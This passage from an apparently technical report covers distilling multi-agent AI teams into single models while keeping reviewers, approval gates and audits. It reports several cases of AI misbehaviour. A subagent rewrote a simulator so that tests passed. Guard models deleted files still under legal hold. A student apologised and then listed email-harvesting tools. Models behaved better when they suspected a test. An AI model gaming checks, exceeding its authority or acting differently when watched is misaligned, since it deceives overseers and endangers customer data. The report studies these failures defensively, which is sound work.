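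The evaluator's improvement is encouraging, since a bad evaluator would choose bad training data, but it is measured by agreement with outside judges, and those judges can be wrong. In one robotics run, the first student's simulated robot failed to push an object and move a lever. The student asked for a revision, and a subagent changed the simulator so that it moved things directly towards the goal instead of applying forces. The tests then passed, and five of the six outside judgments favored this run over the original model's. An evaluator that agreed perfectly with those judges would make the same mistake.

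This was a test run, so it didn't enter the training data. If it had happened on a training task, the evaluator might have ranked it among the best, and the next student would have learned from it. That is close to Armstrong's selection problem, but it's harder to catch here because the same model solves the task, designs the team and judges the result, so a blind spot in its weights affects all three.

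Other runs were more reassuring. One student found that its learned path-planning method examined about five times as many points as a simple rule did. It tried to repair the method, had an independent critic check the work, and left the unfavourable result in its report. Lee and colleagues chose these runs as examples, so they don't show how often either kind of behaviour occurs.

### Losses over ten cycles

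Suppose the first maintenance team always asks before it changes customer data, and each distillation loses 1% of the cases in which the teacher would have asked. After ten cycles the student asks in

0.99^10 ≈ 90.4%

of the cases, so it changes customer data without asking about one time in ten. A developer who compares each student only with its immediate teacher sees a difference of about one percentage point every time, which looks like noise.

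A loss of that size is realistic. In MASS, the score on SWE-bench Verified fell by an average of 1.2% of its value per cycle. This drop is small compared with the variation between trials, so two cycles are too few to tell whether it reflects a steady loss or chance.

The calculation assumes that the team passes on its members' lapses unchanged. In practice a team can repair them or multiply them. Let f_n be the share of cases in which A[n] fails to ask, and let r be the number of lapses by the team for each lapse by a single copy. If each distillation adds another 1%, then for small values

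f_(n+1) = r · f_n + 0.01

| r | After 1 cycle | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 1% | 7.4% | 26% |

If the reviewer catches half of the lapses, r is 0.5 and the total levels off at 2%. In this hopeful case, amplification restores what distillation loses. If instead two agents in the team each have an opportunity to change customer data without asking, and the reviewer catches 40% of the lapses, r is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the total keeps growing. The distillation step is equally good in both cases, so a developer can't judge the whole cycle by measuring that step alone.

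r will probably also rise over time. The reviewer in the next team is a copy of the last student, so as the student becomes less careful about asking, the reviewer becomes less likely to notice when nobody asked. In MASS, the last student also writes the next workflow. If it drops the reviewer from the maintenance team after the fifth cycle, r jumps from 1.2 to 2, and by the seventh cycle the students fail to ask in roughly 30% of cases. The last student also chooses the training data, and it may choose runs without a question because they finish sooner.

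Christiano's original scheme has some protection against this, because the same person leads the team in every round and isn't trained on the student's mistakes. The person can still be misled, but doesn't automatically inherit the models' lapses. MASS has no equivalent inside the cycle, since the outside judges only measured the results. A developer could add one by keeping the reviewer unchanged in every cycle, or by having a person check a sample of the runs before they become training data. The reviewer's blind spots would remain, but they would not grow with each new student.

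## Distilling skills while keeping the checks outside the model

A reviewer that stays the same in every cycle has to be outside the student, and a developer can keep other safeguards outside too. The options between a full team and one unsupervised model include training a small model for each role, training only the orchestrator, writing the team's methods down as instructions or harness rules, and training one student for the whole job while adding outside checks.

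### A small model for each role

*ProST* (2025) keeps the multi-agent team but runs it on small models. An orchestrator hands out subtasks one at a time, an executor writes code to carry them out, and a critic comments when the executor can't fix its own error. The harness runs these roles, whereas the student in MASS decided whether to delegate. The tasks come from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as email and payments.

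The training runs began with a single agent, which attempted 147 tasks at 20 settings of randomness, with hints where it failed, and produced 2,844 successful runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then divided each run among the team's three roles. It could regroup the agent's steps and add messages between roles, but it had to leave the reasoning and code in each step unchanged. This gave 2,708 team runs that worked when the researchers replayed them in AppWorld. The conversion cost about $300, compared with the researchers' estimate of about $24,000 for producing team runs from scratch with a frontier model.

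This inexpensive method has a drawback for safety. The executor's steps were fixed, so no objection in the training text ever changed what the executor did. Claude presumably wrote the objections to fit corrections that the single agent had already made. Every run also ended in success, so the training text gave the critic no examples of a job that should have stopped.

Training began with a few subtasks from each run and added the rest over five passes through the data. Steps with errors had a loss mask of 0. The table gives results for Qwen models with 14 billion parameters.

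| System | Tasks completed | Harder tasks with an unfamiliar app |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Single agent, trained | 34.5% | 16.8% |
| Team, ordinary training | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| Team, *ProST* training | 42.3% | 14.1% |

With Qwen, the team did best on familiar kinds of task, but the trained single agent did best on the harder ones. With Phi-4, the team was ahead on both. The Qwen team used about 22% less computation per task than an untrained single agent with 32 billion parameters, which completed 36.3% of the familiar tasks, but the team needed three large GPUs, one for each role.

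In the maintenance team, this design would keep the separate contexts, the limits on tools, the approval gate and the log. The reviewer is the weak point. The critic in *ProST* runs only after the executor fails, so it would never see a harmful command that worked. It also reads the executor's whole run, while the maintenance reviewer starts with an empty context. A large orchestrator with two smaller agents completed more tasks than a small orchestrator with two larger ones (36.9% against 32.7%), so developers have a reason to use a small model for the reviewer. The study measured task success and computation, but not safety.

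### An orchestrator with 21 choices

In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) trained only the model that decides which agent works next. Their system turns a request in ordinary language, such as a set of meetings to schedule, into a formal planning problem that a conventional program can solve. The first draft often contains errors, so the system has 21 agents, most of which each repair one kind of error.

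The orchestrator, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, reads the draft and the error messages and outputs a number from 0 to 20. The harness then runs the agent with that number. Each number is a single token, so the loss for one decision is simply

L(θ) = −log p_θ(a | s)

where s is the state of the job and a is the agent that the teacher, GPT-5-mini, chose in that state. Only runs that ended in a valid plan became training data, and a separate program, the validator, decided which plans were valid. Three fixed rules handle the easy decisions, for example by calling the syntax agent when there is a syntax error and stopping when the validator accepts the plan. These rules make about 35% of all decisions, and the researchers left such decisions out of the training data.

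| Test family | Solved with GPT-5-mini choosing | Solved with the trained orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | 91.6% | 94.9% |
| Natural Plan | 51.5% | 88.8% |
| Classical planning | 93.0% | 95.8% |

The cost of orchestration fell from about $0.18–0.22 per task to $0.004. That figure excludes the repair agents, most of which still make their own model calls.

This orchestrator outputs only a number that picks one of 21 options, so it can't write a command or a misleading assignment. Each choice carries at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, so the next agent has to take the details from the request and the draft. This means the orchestrator can't lose a warning by leaving it out of an assignment. However, the number doesn't include a reason for the choice, so an overseer can see which agent ran but not why.

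For the maintenance team, the choices could include "call the reviewer", "ask a person" and "stop". A filter that keeps only finished, working changes would leave few examples of stopping, so the developer should put the important cases in the fixed rules. For example, if a change touches customer data, the harness can call a person without querying the model.

The validator checks whether a plan reaches the goal in the formal problem, but not whether the formal problem matches the request. If a repair agent drops the condition that nobody is free on Friday, a plan that schedules meetings on Friday will pass. Mangannavar and colleagues did not measure safety either.

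### Skills and rules that people can read

A developer can also put a team's methods into files instead of weights. A skill is a bundle of instructions, code and other resources that an agent loads when it needs them. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to turn a team that passes work between agents into a single agent that chooses among skills. A person can read and edit a skill without retraining the model.

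*From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies which parts of a multi-agent team are worth keeping in a skill. Its method, AdaSkill, always keeps the team's tools and factual knowledge and drops handoffs, voting and debate. The rest is guidance, meaning instructions for what to do in a given situation, including decision gates, retries and stopping rules. AdaSkill keeps guidance only where it predicts a higher score.

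To predict this, the developer runs an agent several times on the same question and compares every pair of runs. Let ρ be the rank correlation between how differently two runs approached the task and how far apart they scored. Then

F = 1 − ρ

When F is near 0, runs that take different approaches also get different scores, so steering the agent towards a good approach should help. When F is near 1 or higher, the guidance may only rule out other good approaches. AdaSkill keeps the guidance if F is below a threshold.

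The same guidance can help or hurt depending on what the score measures. On one set of textbook problems in estimating causal effects, it raised the normalised score by 19.6 points when the score counted correct choices of method, but lowered it by 10.3 points when the score measured numerical error. Over 16 such comparisons, the benefit of guidance fell as F rose (r = −0.80).

Across 11 data-science datasets, the resulting single agents were 2.4 to 17.7 times as fast as the original systems and did better on five of six overall measures. The cost fell from $13.63 to $4.26 in feature engineering, which prepares data for a predictive model, but rose from $0.17 to $0.21 in causal estimation.

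Xu and colleagues did not measure safety, and their selection rule could easily remove a safeguard. An instruction such as "Ask before changing customer data" counts as guidance, so it stays only if guidance seems to raise the score. Adding a safety score might not help, because if harm is rare, all the trial runs will probably get the same one. F is then undefined, and AdaSkill drops the guidance by default. A developer should exempt safety rules from this selection.

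Even when a rule stays in the skill, its effect depends on the model that follows it. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, report that a skill can greatly improve a strong model's results but make a weak model perform worse than it would with no skill. They suggest that the strong model supplies steps that the skill leaves implicit. A person checking the skill may also fill in a missing step without noticing that it is missing.

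A rule in the harness doesn't have this problem, because ordinary code carries it out. In harness distillation, a developer uses a teacher's runs to write or improve such rules. In their survey, Luo and colleagues describe the goal as choosing the harness that maximises

E[U] − λ_C · C − λ_L · L − λ_R · Γ

where U is the agent's score on a task, C is cost, L is delay and Γ is operational risk. The λs set how much each of these matters. Unlike the survey's definition of competence, this formula includes risk explicitly, but a developer who sets λ_R to 0 gets a harness chosen only for its score, speed and price.

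A developer who turns the checklist item "verify the result" into a harness rule has to choose a test, connect it to the current output and decide what happens if the test fails. The harness might block the next action, request a revision and call a person after a fixed number of attempts. Mistakes in this translation can be hard to see. For example, a reviewer that always runs and one that runs only when two agents disagree may produce the same results on routine jobs. Recovery rules also depend on what the failed action did. Repeating a read after a timeout is usually harmless, but repeating a payment could charge a customer twice. Luo and colleagues suggest testing each new rule on an exception it should allow and a case it should block. Their discussion of harness distillation includes no safety measurements.

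*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse and trained harness rules into a model. A reviewing agent that could read the rules checked each of the model's responses before it ran and corrected only the faulty ones. The model then trained on the resulting runs. Without the special harness, its average task success rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% that the untrained model reached with the harness. It also used 27–86% fewer tokens than the untrained model with the harness.

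These savings came with lapses. Ye and colleagues tracked 28 behaviours on tasks where the untrained model had shown them only with the harness. The student reproduced them 82.3% of the time on average. For example, it left pre-filled spreadsheet cells alone in 24 of 26 tasks and avoided repeating failed calls in 22 of 31. That may be good enough for spreadsheets, but a student that asked for approval before only 24 of 26 risky deployments would be dangerous without a gate. The training text also left out the rejected responses and the reviewer's comments, so the student had no examples of how to respond to a rejection.

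### One student with outside checks

In the remaining design, the developer trains a single student to do the whole job but keeps permissions, approval and review outside it. The maintenance student reads the request, writes the change and runs the tests. The harness keeps the deployment credentials, starts a separate reviewer with an empty context and waits for the person's decision. The developer loses the handoffs between agents and the limits on what each agent reads, but keeps most of the other safeguards.

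The developer may have to adjust the harness to the new model. Luo and colleagues warn that controls set for a strong teacher may intervene too late for a smaller student. Training the student for its harness may also help. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) asks the same teacher for its next action with and without the harness, then trains the student to prefer the action chosen with the harness. This worked better than ordinary on-policy distillation with the same harness on several benchmarks of long tasks, and the students learned to recover when stuck. These gains are in task performance and don't show whether the students also behaved more safely.

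The reviewer needs good instructions too. In another test, with two frontier models, Ye and colleagues had each model do a task and review its own proposed responses in a separate context. Average success rose from 68.6% to only 69.2% when the reviewer had no special rules, but it rose to 81.1% when the reviewer had them. The maintenance reviewer should therefore receive the company's rules about customer data along with the code.

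| Design for the maintenance team | What the developer trains | What stays outside | Main running cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model for each role | Orchestrator, coder and reviewer | Separate contexts, credentials, approval gate, log | Three small models | A small reviewer may miss more |
| Orchestrator with fixed choices | Only the choice of the next agent | Coder, reviewer, tests, fixed rules, approval gate | Coder and reviewer at full price | Choices come without reasons |
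| Skills and harness rules | No weights | Readable instructions, coded rules, approval gate | One agent that reads the skill in each run | The agent may ignore a skill, and rules cover only foreseen cases |
| One student with outside checks | The whole job except review | Credentials, reviewer, approval gate, log of actions | One small model plus reviews | The student reads everything |

### The cost of the checks

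Developers distill teams to save money, and keeping a reviewer and an approval gate may reduce the savings, but some checks cost almost nothing. Withholding a credential takes no model call, and a validator is an ordinary program. Checks that need judgement are expensive, especially if they run at every step. In *Harness-Zero*, reviewing every response made chemistry tasks take 2.4 times as long during data collection.

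Reviewing only the finished change is much cheaper. Suppose, with invented prices, that the full maintenance team costs $5 per run in model calls, the student costs $1 and a review by a separate model costs $0.50. A person takes five minutes to approve a change, which costs another $5. If the model reviews a share p of the student's runs and the person reviews a share h, the average cost per run is

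1 + 0.5p + 5h

| Arrangement | Cost of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Full team, person approves every run | $10,000 |
| Student without review | $1,000 |
| Student, model reviews one run in twenty | $1,025 |
| Student, model reviews every run | $1,500 |
| Student, model reviews every run, person one in twenty | $1,750 |
| Student, model and person review every run | $6,500 |

At these prices, the objection to using a model reviewer is weak, but the objection to requiring human approval is much stronger. The student is still far cheaper than the team when a model reviews every run. But distillation doesn't make human approval faster, so if a person has to approve everything, most of the remaining cost is that person's time.

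Sampling suits faults that recur and that someone can repair. If the student makes the same mistake in 59 runs, random review of one run in twenty has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

On average, though, 19 faulty runs go unreviewed before a reviewer sees one. Someone can fix all 19 afterwards if the mistake is a badly formatted log, but even one run that deletes the only copy of a customer's records does damage that a later review can't undo.

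Now suppose that one run in 1,000 contains a single harmful act that nobody can undo, and that the reviewer recognises such acts 90% of the time. If the model reviews every run before anything takes effect, the act gets through 10% of the time. If it reviews one run in twenty, the act gets through

1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 95.5%

of the time. Reviewing every run costs $475 more per 1,000 runs and prevents 0.855 more harmful acts on average, or about $556 for each act prevented. For a company with customer data, that is probably a bargain.

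Human approval of every run is harder to justify. If the person catches half of the harmful acts that the reviewer misses, approving every run instead of one in twenty costs about $100,000 for each additional act prevented. Some accidents cost more than that, but most maintenance jobs can't cause such an accident. The true cost may also be higher, since people become less attentive as they see more requests.

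The person's time is better spent on runs selected by what they could damage. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 changes would delete or rewrite customer data. Having the person approve those 50 costs $250, the same as checking a random one in twenty, which would catch only two or three of them. The harness has to identify these changes from the tools and credentials they need, because a careless student could describe a deletion as routine cleaning. It also has to hold each change until the person decides.

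This will miss harm done through a permitted channel that looks harmless, so the model reviewer should still check every run. The developer can also make some actions reversible. Regular backups may cost less than having a person review every deletion, but they don't help if the student sends customer data outside the company.

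## Testing whether the student is as safe as the system it replaces

Before a developer hands the maintenance team's work to a student, someone should measure whether the change makes harm more likely. Searches up to December 2026 found no study that measured an overseen team's safeguards, trained a single model on the team's runs and then measured the same safeguards in that model. In *AgentArk*, Luo and colleagues tested reasoning instead. The survey of agent distillation lists four benchmarks for agent safety and security, any of which a developer could run on both a team and its student.

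### The nearest published test

The closest study, *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers a single check. It tested small models that guard a user's device. A larger model in the cloud sends requests, such as deleting a file, and the guard carries out each one, skips it or asks the user. In one run, a guard correctly deleted a file whose legal hold had ended, then four items later deleted a file that was still on hold. When the earlier file was an ordinary one, the same guard asked the user about the held file.

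Each pair of test queues differed in one early item, which was ordinary in one queue and a look-alike (an item whose restriction had ended) in the other. Later violations were more common with the look-alike in all 13 models, though in two the increase could be due to chance. In the worst case, Nemotron-3.5, the share of runs with a later violation rose from 5% to 53%.

Tian and colleagues then trained eleven of the guards on the decisions of a model that rarely made this mistake, using queues that always contained both a restricted item and a look-alike. On new examples of the same kinds of task, every student avoided violations after a look-alike in at least 99.9% of runs. For two students, the improvement did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task. When the training queues had no look-alikes, one student's safe rate fell from 82% before training to 42%.

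So distillation can put a check into a model's weights, and a before-and-after test can show that it did. But the teacher here was a single model, and the guard could read each item's status in its record. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training can't make a model respect the limits of its authority when those limits appear nowhere in the text it reads. The two results are compatible, since a maintenance student could learn to look for a legal hold in a file's record but couldn't learn from training that the finance department withdrew its permission by phone this morning.

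### Why equal task scores are not enough

Repairing software as well as the team did shows that the student is useful. In their survey, Luo and colleagues distinguish usefulness on new tasks from whether the student keeps a particular ability once the teacher is gone, and from whether that ability causes the behaviour. For example, a student might undo a faulty change after a test fails because the model learned to do so, because a skill file recommends it, or because the harness forces it. A working program at the end doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

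The same goes for a student that never deploys without permission during testing, and the cause matters as soon as someone runs it in another harness. To find the cause, the developer can return one part of the system to its state before distillation and repeat the same tasks:

Δ_Z = U(student system) − U(student system with Z restored)

Z is the part, such as the weights or a harness rule, and U is the average score. When Z is a safeguard, U has to measure harm, because the task score may be the same in both versions.

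The tasks also have to include changes that the gate should block, since a broken gate lets sound changes through too.

### Five systems on the same tasks

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents under pressure over several turns, treats safety as a property of a model running in a particular harness and environment. A fair comparison has to vary the model and the harness separately, which requires five systems for the maintenance team.

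| System | What the developer runs |
|---|---|
| Full team | Orchestrator, coder, reviewer, harness and approval gate, as in daily use |
| Team's model without its harness | One copy of the model in a plain loop, with every tool and credential but no reviewer or gate |
| Student alone | The student in the same plain loop |
| Student in the harness | The student without deployment credentials, plus a separate reviewer and the approval gate |
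| Control student | The student's base model trained on single-agent runs of equal quality and format, in the plain loop |

All five should work in a copy of the company's systems, where every command has its usual effect but nothing reaches a customer. They need the same tasks, starting files and budget. Replaying the team's old logs and comparing the next action takes fewer resources, but once the student acts differently from the team, the log doesn't show what would have happened next.

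Suppose the developer counts harmful runs per 1,000 and gets these invented results:

| Model | Plain loop | In the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Team's model | 40 | 2 |
| Student | 20 | 5 |
| Control student | 35 | – |

The right-hand column shows the practical result for the developer, which is that replacing the team with the student raises harm from 2 runs to 5. In the plain loop, which compares the weights alone, the student does half as much harm as the team's model. Someone who tested only the models would conclude that distillation had improved safety, which is true of the weights but not of the whole system.

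Comparing the columns shows that the harness lets through 5% of the harmful runs by the team's model but 25% of the student's. More of the student's may get through because its remaining mistakes look more routine, or because its confident reviews of its own work make the reviewer more likely to approve it. The full team also divides the job among several contexts, so its advantage over the bare model combines the effects of that division and the gate. Running the team with only the gate removed would separate the two effects.

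The control student produces 15 more harmful runs per 1,000 than the real student, so something in the team's logs made the real student safer than ordinary practice at being an agent would have. Without a control, a developer can mistake the effects of a terse writing style for the teacher's habits, as Dang and colleagues showed with format-matched students. One way to build a control may be to adapt the conversion method in *ProST*, which makes single-agent runs look like a team's log.

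If the student and the team's model have different base models, the developer should also test the student's base model before training. The developer should test more than one student, because Dang's three students varied widely.

### An outcome for each safeguard

The student may keep one safeguard and lose another, so a single safety score would hide most of what the developer needs to know. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* similarly argues that refusals don't show whether an agent stays within its authority when it accepts a job. Each safeguard needs its own test, with a situation that calls for it and an outcome that can be counted.

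| Safeguard | Test situation | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Limited context | A fake customer record lies among the files | Runs in which any of it appears in a report or an outgoing request |
| Limited tool permissions | The student holds a credential that the job doesn't need | Runs in which it uses the credential |
| Separate review | The student makes mistakes of its own during ordinary work | Share of the mistakes that a check catches before the command runs |
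| Human approval | Some actions need approval and similar ones do not | Requests before risky actions, and needless requests before harmless ones |
| Logged messages | An overseer reads the trace up to a certain step | How often the overseer predicts the next action, and whether editing a handoff changes it |
| Power to stop one agent | A stop order arrives halfway through a job | Actions taken after the order |
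| Cautious habits | The request is ambiguous and a reversible option exists | Runs with a destructive act |

The review test has to use the student's own mistakes, because planted errors would hide its bias towards its own work.

Safety tests should give more weight to what the student does than to what it says. In Shang and colleagues' distillation experiments, a half-trained student was asked for tools to harvest email addresses. It replied "I'm sorry" and then described some popular tools, an answer that a scorer looking for apologies would have recorded as a refusal.

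Safety tests need to measure completed work as well as harm, since an agent that refuses every job does no damage. Tian and colleagues accepted a student only if it completed ordinary items, and asked the user about them, at close to its original rates. They also set limits in advance on how far its general ability could fall, mostly 4 or 5 percentage points. This is a non-inferiority test, which the student passes only if the whole range of plausible differences stays within the limit. A limit of 5 points is reasonable for an exam score but far too loose for the rate of deleting customer data, which the multi-agent system might do once in 10,000 runs.

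### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the student completes n independent test runs without deleting any customer data. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^n

The highest rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the student's true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 runs if one of them fails.

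Showing that the student is no worse than the team is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate had doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the developer would need about 185,000 runs of each system. At the invented prices of $5 per team run and $1 per student run, this would cost about $1.1 million. No person could approve that many changes, so a script would have to replace the human approver, and the test would no longer measure whether a tired person approves changes too readily.

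Testing only the tasks that could cause harm greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If only 5% of maintenance jobs touch customer data and the other 95% can't cause this kind of harm, 1,500 clean runs on the risky jobs are enough to show that the rate of harm is below 0.2% on those jobs, and so below 1 in 10,000 across all jobs.

Repeating a few tasks many times provides much less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If the 30,000 runs consist of 100 attempts at each of 300 tasks, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.1, they are worth about 2,750 independent runs. The upper bound is then 0.11% instead of 0.01%. Tian and colleagues accounted for this by grouping related runs when calculating their margins of error.

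An average failure rate can also mislead when the same request is repeated. If every item carries the same risk, a guard that wrongly releases restricted items 5% of the time has a 51% chance of releasing a given item at least once in 14 requests. If half the items carry a 10% risk and the rest none, the average chance is 39%. Tian and colleagues therefore measured repeats directly, sending refused requests ten times each in fresh sessions. The worst-affected guard released the item at least once in about three cases out of four. The maintenance harness should count retries as part of the same job.

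### Rare cases and changed tasks

The 3/n bound applies only to situations like those in the test, and even a small change can raise the failure rate above it. Qwen3.8-27B, the model that Tian and colleagues chose as their teacher, committed no violations in 1,536 runs with an ordinary earlier item, so the bound on its failure rate was about 0.2%. When a look-alike replaced that one item, the model committed 17 violations in 1,536 runs, or 1.1%, more than five times the bound. With a different decoding setting, it committed no violations in either version.

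The first 1,536 runs would have given the developer no warning. More runs of the same kind would have lowered the bound and made it more misleading. It is better to vary some of the runs, for example by changing the order of the jobs or putting an approved exception just before a forbidden case. The developer should also keep some kinds of task out of both training and early testing. A student trained on library updates might then face its first database migration in the final test.

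Some dangerous cases are too rare for anyone to think of, so a test can't estimate how often they occur. This is a reason to keep a gate on irreversible actions even if the student gets a perfect score.

### Models that suspect a test

The student may also behave differently during a test because it detects that it is being tested. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that suspicions of being evaluated appeared more often in their outputs than in those of its other recent models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

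Suspicion can distort a safety test because models sometimes behave differently when they think they are being tested. Tangermann, in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*, quotes Anthropic's finding that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would "generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. A developer can't fix this just by discarding the runs in which the model mentions its suspicion, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words.

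Anthropic now also looks for evaluation awareness, the model's suspicion that it is being tested, in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in one audit received a high score, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. A high score means that the internal evidence links the suspicion to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed, or even whether they made the model look better or worse.

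How much this weakens the 3/n bound depends on which runs the student suspects are tests. Suppose it suspected a test in a random 43% of the 30,000 clean runs, making those runs worthless. That leaves 17,100 useful runs and a bound of about 1.8 in 10,000, which is not much worse than the original 1 in 10,000. But the student probably suspects mostly the strangest tests, which are often the ones that give it an opportunity to do serious harm. If it recognises every such test, a clean record on these tests shows only how it behaves when it believes someone is watching.

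Training may make this worse. *where we are on evaluation awareness* collects evidence that evaluation awareness grows during reinforcement learning, which many developers use after imitation. Deleting remarks such as "this may be a test" from the team's logs could also teach the student to leave them out without making it less likely to suspect a test. Nobody seems to have tested this in students distilled from agent teams.

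The best remedy is to test the student on real work. For a few weeks, the team can keep doing the maintenance while the student receives a copy of every request and works on a copy of the program. The developer can then compare the two systems on the same jobs. This adds about $1 to each job at the earlier prices. Real requests won't include many dangerous cases, so the developer still needs to construct tests for those, preferably from incidents in the company's own records.

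### The old team as auditor

Once the student has taken over, the developer can keep the old team of agents to check a sample of the student's runs. The harness picks runs at random and adds every run that used a sensitive credential. The team can audit each run in two ways.

In the cheaper audit, the team's reviewer starts with an empty context and reads the request, the finished change and the relevant records, but not the student's reasoning. Tian and colleagues tried a similar check as a gate, having the same model judge each release again in a fresh context. This removed the effect of the look-alike in six of the seven models tested, but it took an extra call for each release and made the guards ask the user more often.

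In their study's run with the two legal holds, every decision before the violation was correct, so an auditor searching for an earlier mistake would find nothing. Some guards even wrote in their summaries that the legal department had released the held file. The auditor should therefore look up the file's current status and compare it with what the student did.

In the fuller audit, the developer restores the program to its state before the student's run and gives the whole team the same request. The two sets of changes don't need to match line by line, and rarely will. The developer checks whether the student deleted something the team kept, sent data somewhere the team did not, or went ahead where the team asked first. A person then examines the disagreements. Repeating one run in twenty adds an average of 25 cents per run in model calls, which is comparable to the cost of other sampled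 review.

The developer also has to know how much the auditor misses. Suppose the student does 20,000 runs in a month and the team audits a random 1,000. The developer separately gives the team 100 runs with known harm, and it flags 80. If it finds 2 harmful runs in the real sample, the best estimate for the whole month is

2 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 50

If the audit finds no harmful runs, the upper bound on their rate is 3 / (1,000 × 0.8), or about 0.4%, which still allows for 75 harmful runs that month. One month's audit is therefore weak evidence about rare harm, but the records come from real jobs and accumulate over time.

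The old team is convenient to use as an auditor because it already has context on the program and applies the standards the student was supposed to learn. For the same reason, it may not flag bad habits that the student learned from it. Agreement between the two shows that the distillation worked, but doesn't show that the student is safe. Dang and colleagues warn that a student of an unsafe teacher may misbehave on tasks the teacher never saw, and argue that a model's safety record should include its distillation history. At least one reviewer in the audit should come from another model family, and a person should read some of the runs that every reviewer approved.

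The audit team also has to stay fixed. If the developer replaces its members with copies of the latest student, the auditor will change along with the model it checks. Before switching to the student, the developer should decide which findings would send the work back to the original multi-agent team, such as a single unapproved deletion of customer data. Going back will be harder once the company is used to paying a fifth as much for model calls.
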